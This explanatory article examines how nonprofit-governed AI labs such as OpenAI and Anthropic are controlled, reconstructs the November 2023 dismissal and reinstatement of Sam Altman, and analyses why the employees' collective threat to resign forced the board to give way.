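# Employee influence and board accountability in nonprofit-governed AI labs

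## How is a nonprofit-governed AI lab controlled?

A nonprofit-governed AI lab is a developer of advanced artificial intelligence in which a charity, or a trust with a public mission, holds control rights that normally belong to investors. The two best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each combines a company that takes investors' money with a mission-bound body that has power over the company's board or management. The founders wanted outside capital without letting investors direct the work. The arrangement came under strain at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

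### The board of an ordinary company

OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, like many large American companies. Delaware Code § 141, *Board of directors*, places the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of a board. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, the board sets long-term plans, oversees the business, and hires and fires executives. Shareholders own the stock but do not manage the company.

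Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. Courts apply both duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, provided that most of them had no conflicting interest in it. A breach of the duty of care generally requires gross negligence, and a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for any carelessness, though not for disloyalty. A board that dismisses a capable chief executive for weak reasons therefore faces fairly little legal risk.

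Shareholders have more power over the board. They elect the directors, and under § 141 the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a cause. They can also inspect the company's records. Cooley's *Delaware amends Section 220* (2025), a law firm's note on the inspection statute, says a shareholder must act in good faith and for a proper purpose, and must describe that purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. Before 2025 the courts required a shareholder who was investigating wrongdoing to show only a "credible basis" to suspect it. Delaware's legislature narrowed the range of records in 2025, after years in which shareholders had obtained directors' emails and texts. Even so, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) cites two later Delaware decisions as signs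 that the "proper purpose" requirement is still easy to meet. Shareholders can use the records in lawsuits, including suits that accuse directors of failing to oversee the company.

### What a charity lacks

A charity has no shareholders. OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015, which it later filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), rules out capital stock and irrevocably dedicates the organisation's property to its purposes. Those purposes are described as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain that a charity's directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit itself, in light of its charitable purposes. A director who gave up profit to serve the mission would therefore be fulfilling those duties.

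Delaware law applies § 141 to nonstock corporations by replacing "stockholders" with "members". In some nonprofits, the members are people outside the board, such as a club's subscribers. OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 made the serving directors the only members, although its certificate had provided that there would be no members at all. Under these bylaws, the members elect the directors each year, may remove them and may inspect the books, and only the members may amend the bylaws. Since the members are the directors, the board holds all these powers over itself. Aprill and colleagues note that this arrangement is common among Delaware charities.

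State attorneys general are the main enforcers of a charity's purposes, and two have a role in OpenAI's case. Delaware's can act to protect the charity's assets and to see that directors perform their duties. California's may have authority over charitable assets there because OpenAI does so much of its business in the state, but only Delaware has authority over who sits on the board. The federal tax authority, the IRS, checks that a charity keeps to a valid charitable purpose, but generally does not require that purpose to be the original one. Private parties have very little power to enforce a charity's purposes. Delaware allows only members to bring a derivative action, a suit on the organisation's own behalf. Ousted directors might be able to bring a similar suit, and in rare cases a court could authorise someone else to sue.

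In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues were not optimistic that anyone would use these powers. They described Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and regulators' budgets as depleted. They proved partly wrong in 2025, when California's attorney general obtained written conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. The attorney general's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. Still, an enforcer with strong leverage during a restructuring is not equivalent to shareholders, who can act in any year.

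An enforcer would also have difficulty measuring the directors' performance. Shareholders can look at profits or the share price, but no annual figure shows whether OpenAI's directors are achieving its stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter makes the directors representatives of "humanity", according to *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from the days after the dismissal, but humanity has no annual meeting at which to raise complaints.

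### OpenAI as it stood in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 solely as a charity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they could expect from donations. They announced a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

The cap limits how much an investor can receive. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes the Observer's view that this original cap was "so high that it might as well not exist". Contrary to a common misunderstanding, later investors did not get the same multiple. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated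 the cap with each investor, and that Altman put it in "single digits" by 2021. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years, so it would do little to limit a patient investor.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's businesses through its right to manage them, not through the size of its ownership share. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the structure. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the businesses below it. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and it owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft owned the rest. The nonprofit's own equity was about 2%, according to 2023 reporting cited in the *November update* from Not For Private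 Gain, a group that campaigned against the later restructuring. The nonprofit also had a claim on all profits above the caps.

Under OpenAI's structure, Microsoft had a large financial stake but elected no directors. By November 2023 it had invested $13 billion, Fortune (2023) reported, and it owned 49% of the company it had invested in. Feldman and colleagues add that it had rights to up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. The operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try, and suggested that they think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

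Employees also had a financial stake, in the form of profit units instead of ordinary shares. The Information, a technology news site, described these units as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a company that held staff units, sets out the terms. A quarter of the units vested, or became the employee's to keep, on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees could not transfer units without the company's consent. In practice they waited for a tender offer, an organised sale to investors, and the nonprofit-owned manager decided its timing, price, size and participants. The first page of the contract carried a notice that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

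Six directors governed OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. The other three, who did not work there, were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University. OpenAI had promised in 2019 that only a minority of directors would hold financial stakes in the company at any one time, and that only directors without stakes would vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

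The bylaws made it easy for a majority of these six to remove a colleague. A special meeting of the board ordinarily required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act without a meeting only if all the directors consented in writing. But the power to remove a director belonged to the members, who were the same six people, and a majority of the members could act by written consent without a meeting or prior notice. Four of the six could therefore remove the other two from the board and then, as the only remaining directors, dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

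The bylaws date from 2016 and allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended them at least once. The power of removal seems to have survived, since *Non-profit motives* described it in November 2023 as one that a majority of directors still held.

### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

A company can write a mission into its structure without putting a charity in control by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) calls the form relatively new. Anthropic uses it, and OpenAI's for-profit arm adopted it in the 2025 restructuring. The form lets directors put something ahead of profit, but it adds no new enforcer, because shareholders still elect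 the board unless the company has some further arrangement. In an essay that Feldman and colleagues quote, Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes such companies, called the form "a good start" for OpenAI but warned that it would not ensure accountability on its own.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can choose some of the company's directors. The trustees take over part of the shareholders' voting role, and any influence they have depends on whom they put on the board. They do not manage Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit managed the companies beneath it in 2023.

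### Formal and practical control

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal control as a board can have, meaning the rights to vote, sign, appoint and remove. Altman used to offer this as reassurance, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes that remark along with the philosopher Toby Ord's reply after Altman was reinstated, that "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

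OpenAI's directors had the formal power to fire Altman, and they used it. But they lacked practical control, which belongs to the people whose cooperation a lab needs to keep working. OpenAI needed its researchers, ran on Microsoft's cloud computers, and expected to raise more money from investors. The researchers, Microsoft and the investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but any of them could seriously harm OpenAI by withdrawing their support. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power inside the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board".

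The staff-unit contract is a small example of how formal and day-to-day control can differ. On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit governed the units through the manager it owned. Altman signed for the manager as its chief executive, and for the unitholders under a power of attorney. The board therefore exercised its day-to-day authority over its employees' wealth through Altman, whom it was supposed to supervise.

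Being legally accountable to an enforcer is also different from explaining decisions to the public. An attorney general can investigate a charity's directors and take them to court, and can do much of this in private. Directors who satisfy the attorney general have legally answered for their conduct, even if nobody else learns their reasons. A board can also publish a long and candid statement that no court will ever test. In an ordinary company, legal accountability and disclosure are somewhat more closely linked, because shareholders can demand records and sue over what they find. At OpenAI in 2023, the nonprofit's members had the right to inspect its books, but those members were the directors themselves. Employees, Microsoft and the public had no such right.

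## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back late on Tuesday 21 November. In between, two other people served as chief executive, Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, and nearly all the staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign.

Much of the detail became public only in 2025 and 2026, through testimony and text messages in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The witnesses were recalling events from about two or more years earlier, and some had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, valued his holding in the company at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

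### The vote and the announcement

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left OpenAI's board in 2023 and were not replaced. The board shrank from nine members to six, so a majority now took four votes instead of five. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. At the request of the independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner), he compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct and sent it only to them.

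On Thursday 16 November, all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document along with other exhibits from the trial.

The directors told Altman he was fired on a video call at about noon, Pacific time, the next day. By Altman's account, which Elizabeth Lopatto reported in her trial coverage for The Verge, he told them it was "a terrible way to execute it", and they answered that it was too late to stop. Within half an hour Sutskever set up a second call to tell Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman.

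OpenAI (2023) gave one reason in a public statement soon afterwards. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. It no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misrepresented. The board thanked him for his contributions, said a search for a permanent successor was under way, and noted that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. It also announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but stay in his job, reporting to the chief executive. Brockman had lost his board seat as well, but this was clear only from the statement's list of the four remaining directors.

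A few hours later, Brockman wrote to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit," in a note he also posted on X (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki (the director of research), Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, left the same day. Sutskever defended the board's decision at an all-staff meeting. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

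### The weekend talks

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives urged the board to resign and hand over to new directors. On Saturday 18 November, the press reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

According to Sutskever, the executives argued at one meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, though he recalled her putting it more directly. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

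The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei had helped to found after leaving senior roles at OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever gave the fullest account of the talks in his deposition. He said that Toner told the other directors on a call, on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, followed. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify, and the proposal went no further. He described the discussions as extremely brief. When the deposition became public, The Information pointed out that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

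Sutskever testified that he had been very unhappy about the proposal, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive of them. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' support. Their accounts of the call may not conflict, because Sutskever had said he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic made the approach.

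At the trial in May 2026, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. Lopatto reported that she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever also confirmed the talks at the trial. The talks are therefore well established, but two people's recollections differ on how much support there was for a merger.

Meanwhile, negotiations over Altman continued on Sunday 19 November, when he and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acted as a mediator. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between early that evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept "a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare "plan b".

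During the night Altman asked Murati, who was talking to the directors, which way things were going. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors did not want him to join their meeting. They were still convinced that he had to leave and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman asked why they had said all weekend that they wanted him back. He also offered to "just walk away if that helps".

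On Sunday night, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati as chief executive after she had held the post for two days. In a statement that day, the board called Altman's dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Shear published a plan for his first 30 days that included investigating the dismissal and reorganising management. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) quotes him as saying he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

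Microsoft responded the same night by promising to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new AI research subsidiary. Brockman said the first leaders would include Pachocki, Madry and Sidor, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The Decoder noted on Monday that Altman's move was reportedly not final, and that the announcement was a stopgap while he, Brockman and the investors looked for a way to get the board to leave. Nadella said in interviews that day that he would back Altman at either company.

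### The staff letter

Wired made the staff letter public on Monday 20 November in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. In his overnight messages, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the full text. The letter never argues that Altman had been candid with the board. Its complaints concern the directors' conduct:

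- The process by which they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company", and their conduct showed that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI.
- They had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts.
- The executives who tried to cooperate with them had increasingly realised that they could not carry out their duties and were negotiating in bad faith.
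- Within two days they had replaced Murati as interim chief executive, against the company's best interests.
- They had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Sutskever's testimony broadly supports the last complaint. The complaint about Murati is less straightforward. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Murati had also supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Her signature came first, but few of the other employees who signed can have known of her part in the dismissal, since Toner said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor.

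The signatories demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former Salesforce executive, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The signatories had to ask the directors to choose their own successors because, under the 2016 bylaws, only directors could elect new directors.

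The wording of the threat is ambiguous. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, and that Microsoft had assured them there were positions there for everyone. Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently" unless the board meets the demands. They set no date, and the word "may" left each signatory free to stay.

The letter complained about the lack of evidence but did not ask for an investigation or for the board to publish its reasons. It did not seek a board seat or vote for employees, or any change to the nonprofit's control of the company. It did not specify whether reinstating Altman and Brockman meant restoring their board seats as well as their jobs, and it did not mention pay or the employees' profit units.

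Employees kept signing the letter through Monday, which explains most of the disagreement between published counts. Neowin reported nearly 500 signatures, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported slightly more. Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, then put the count at about 650 of 770 employees, and Will Depue later put it at 730. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, gives 747 by the end of the day.

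That last figure, 747, is the best attested because it comes from people with direct knowledge and was reported with both a time and a total number of employees. Another widely cited count, 745, is only two lower. Field, writing in 2026, gives "more than 750", which could also be right if a few more people signed on Tuesday. If 747 employees signed, that was 97% of the staff, and 23 did not sign.

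### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever was among the signatories, so he was demanding his own resignation from the board. He posted on X that morning, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." By 10.45 a.m. Eastern time, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) had reported his apology and his threat to quit in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

Over the weekend, staff had pressed him to change his position, according to The Irish Times. He testified in 2026 that he had avoided the internet for most of that time and did not know at first about Microsoft's proposal. Fortune (2026) reported that he said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. But he did not withdraw his criticisms of Altman, and he told the court that Altman's conduct had not been "conducive to any grand goal".

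D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out. They were three of the four remaining directors, so they had a majority and could presumably have removed Sutskever the same way the four had removed Altman and Brockman. But if the 2016 rules on unanimous written consent still applied, the three could no longer use it to make board decisions while he stayed.

Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked whether it was for real this time, she told him that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

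The dispute took nearly two more days to resolve. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the remaining directors were prepared to test whether employees would really leave. OpenAI's investors backed the staff and explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, told employees in a memo that the two sides would talk again in the morning.

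### The settlement

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The technology news site GeekWire reported the names when they became public at the trial. Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also said that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. Musk's lawyers cited the messages as evidence that Microsoft influenced a board on which it had no formal role.

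By that evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and a risk. Altman did not like the arrangement much either. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it.

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle along those lines late on 21 November, California time. It was already 22 November on the east coast, so accounts give either date for Altman's return. About a week later, Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms in messages to staff. The table compares those terms with the letter's demands.

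| Demand in the staff letter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor, as chair, and Summers joined; Hurd did not |
| Altman reinstated | He returned as chief executive, without a board seat |
| Brockman reinstated | He returned to the company's leadership, without a board seat |

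Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. In return, he gave up his own board seat, accepted that the fourth, D'Angelo, would stay on the board that supervised him, and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board less than four months after leaving it.

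The directors who had dismissed Altman accepted his return and, except for D'Angelo, gave up their seats. They kept Altman and Brockman off the new board for a time, and D'Angelo remained as one member who knew first-hand why they had acted. The investigation was another concession to them, which the staff had not sought. The new board assigned it to a committee of Taylor and Summers, leaving out D'Angelo, who had taken part in the events under review. On 8 December Taylor announced that the committee had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

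Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, which the letter had not requested either. Murati became chief technology officer again. Sutskever lost his board seat. Altman wrote that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI, but Sutskever left in 2024. The employees got most of what they had demanded without having to resign. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor, who had quit on the first day, came back, and Altman told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

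## Why could OpenAI's staff force the board to give way?

OpenAI's employees had no vote on the nonprofit's board and no legal right to an explanation from it. Their power came from threatening to leave together unless the board met their demand. Such a threat works only if the departures would do serious damage and the board believes the employees might go. Several circumstances strengthened the threat in November 2023, and some had little to do with what employees thought of Sam Altman.

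### Skills the board could not replace

The board controlled OpenAI's software, trained models and brand, but it could not run the company without people who understood the systems. Much of that knowledge, such as why an earlier training run failed or which shortcuts are safe when a service is overloaded, exists only in employees' heads. Few people elsewhere had built models as large as OpenAI's.

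Outside observers thought OpenAI would be worth little without its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying the company would be "a shell of what it once was". Jones (2023) used almost the same image in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the staff letter, wrote that without Altman and Greg Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

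The number of signatories mattered as much as their talent. A lab can lose several senior researchers and carry on, because their colleagues know enough to cover for them and train replacements. If nearly everyone leaves in the same week, too few colleagues remain to do either.

The board also had little time. An investor quoted by The Irish Times said that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their salaries. OpenAI's customers were approaching the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere in case they needed a new supplier. Even if the employees were bluffing, OpenAI risked losing business while the board waited to find out.

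### California's ban on non-competes

A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes most of these agreements void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that even a limited restriction on competing is generally unenforceable against an employee. A researcher at OpenAI's San Francisco office could therefore resign and immediately start work at a competitor.

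In Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, the law at the time let employers enforce non-competes against highly paid staff, usually for up to 18 months. If OpenAI could have enforced such agreements, its employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker. Few of them would have wanted to spend 18 months away from AI research, and other companies would have been reluctant to hire them on those terms.

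Although California bans noncompete agreements, trade secret law still protected OpenAI's code, data and unpublished methods. Most competitors that hired the team would therefore have had to rebuild a great deal, probably under scrutiny from OpenAI's lawyers.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft was better placed than other employers to hire OpenAI's staff because it already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports Satya Nadella's testimony that Microsoft's investments gave it OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use and sell the technology, although OpenAI could also sell it. Microsoft also supplied the supercomputers OpenAI used. Employees who moved there could have continued much of the same work on the same kind of machines.

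Nadella said as much during the crisis, in a remark quoted by Windows Central: "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He was trying to reassure customers, so he had a reason to sound confident. It is less clear whether Microsoft could have kept improving the models without OpenAI's researchers, and how hard it tried to hire them suggests that Nadella had doubts.

GeekWire reconstructed Microsoft's preparations from more than 200 court documents, many of which Elon Musk's lawyers had selected to support his lawsuit. Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to pledge loyalty and say they would resign. By Saturday evening, about a day after Altman's dismissal became public, Microsoft's lawyers had papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed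 that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on the staff at roughly $25 billion, including the equity they would have lost by leaving, which was almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI. Spread evenly over 770 employees, that would be about $32 million each, though their holdings must have been very unequal.

Microsoft's offer gave employees jobs to fall back on if the negotiation failed. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She also said the offer had "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. If the staff moved to Microsoft, the research would continue inside a company that answered to its shareholders, and the nonprofit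 would be left controlling a company with hardly any staff. Letting OpenAI collapse would not by itself have slowed AI development or made it safer.

Nadella testified that he made the offer because he did not want the employees to start a separate company or "get picked off by these recruiters", and because he hoped to help the board "get control of their own employees". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. His account is compatible with Toner's, since the offer would have strengthened the employees' position even if Microsoft made it mainly to keep the researchers away from competitors. Scott's message suggests that many employees were threatening to resign before Microsoft announced anything, so the offer probably made an existing threat more believable.

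Many OpenAI employees do not seem to have wanted the jobs at Microsoft. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the move to Microsoft a bluff. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft* summarises the same report and adds that Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match employees' pay, and that some of them thought it unlikely to do so. Microsoft's own employees, who had been through layoffs and a salary freeze, were angry about the promise.

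These second-hand summaries do not show how many of the signatories were bluffing. The directors could not tell either, and they could find out only by refusing the demand. If they had refused and the staff had left, the directors could have brought them back only by accepting the terms they had just rejected.

### The tender offer

Employees were also about to sell some of their units in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, which was in its final stages and expected to close as soon as December.

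The tender price was unusually good. Investors had valued OpenAI at about $28 billion in April 2023, according to HRKatha, a human resources news site. At that valuation, units that would fetch $1 million in the tender were worth about $330,000. OpenAI was not issuing new equity in this sale, so the investors' money would go to the employees who sold.

Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without him. The Loadstar, quoting The Information, reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the buyers to abandon the purchase or pay less.

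Formal authority over tenders did not help the nonprofit, because it could not force Thrive to buy. The price depended on what investors thought OpenAI was worth, and many thought it was worth far less without Altman. The tender resumed once he was back, as Heeter and Clark reported within days in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell.

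Equity usually discourages employees from quitting, because those who leave early lose whatever has not vested. The tender gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out their threat to leave, since a mass departure would have ruined the company whose units they hoped to sell. Fortune noted at the time that employees had "a lot to lose" if they followed Altman to Microsoft. Microsoft's promise to make up for lost equity made leaving less risky, at least for employees who believed it.

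An example with invented numbers shows how Microsoft's offer and the tender worked together. Suppose an employee has units worth $1 million at the tender price. If Altman does not return and the employee stays at OpenAI, the units will be worth only $300,000. Microsoft promises to replace the full $1 million, but the employee doubts the promise and values it at $700,000. Without the promise, the employee would end up with $100,000 after leaving, because the units of a deserted company would be nearly worthless.

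| What happens | Value to the employee |
|---|---|
| Altman returns and the tender goes ahead | $1,000,000 |
| Altman stays away; the employee moves to Microsoft | $700,000 |
| Altman stays away; the employee remains at OpenAI | $300,000 |
| Altman stays away; the employee leaves with no promise from Microsoft | $100,000 |

Without Microsoft's promise, staying is worth $300,000 to the employee and leaving is worth $100,000, so a board that knew this could wait for the employee to back down. With the promise, leaving is worth $400,000 more than staying, which makes the threat to leave credible. The employee would still much prefer Altman's return, but the threat is credible as long as a job at Microsoft is better than remaining at a damaged OpenAI.

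The example leaves out salary, friendships and beliefs about the mission. It also leaves out each employee's decision on Monday morning whether to sign a public letter calling the directors incompetent. A single signature would hardly affect the result, but if the letter failed, early signers would be working for a board they had insulted. That risk shrank as more colleagues signed.

### How one signature can lead to a hundred

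The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before that person joins in. If a staff of 100 has one employee at each threshold from 0 to 99, the employee with a threshold of 0 signs a letter without waiting for anyone. That signature is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1 to sign, those two signatures are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

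If the employee with a threshold of 1 is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead, the letter ends up with one signature, because the first employee signs as before but nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw only the two results would probably conclude that the first staff was united against its board and the second was content with it, though 99 of the 100 employees are the same in both.

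Let F(n) be the number of employees whose threshold is n or less. When n people have signed, F(n) people in total are willing to sign, so signing continues as long as F(n) is greater than n and stops when the two are equal. For the first staff, F(n) is n + 1 until everyone has signed. For the second, F(1) is 1, so signing stops after one person.

A small change can restart the cascade. If a job offer lowers every threshold above zero by one, the two employees who were waiting for two signatures need only one, and the letter again collects all 100 signatures. An executive who signs without waiting for others has the same effect, because the letter then starts with two signatures instead of one.

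Several senior managers signed the OpenAI employees' letter, and Mira Murati's name came first. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a meeting the weekend before the letter at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. Once these managers had signed the letter, junior employees had less reason to fear that their managers would punish them for signing too. The board also lost the people who could most easily have kept OpenAI running during a walkout.

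Employees could see what their colleagues were doing. According to *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company’s Future* (2023), apparently a blog's copy of a news report, the letter was on an internal message board. On X, Murati and several other employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people," and Altman replied to many of them with heart emojis. Brown wrote, "Everyone at @OpenAI is united." In a Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom, an employee explained why the number of signatures was rising on Monday, saying, "More are signing as they wake up."

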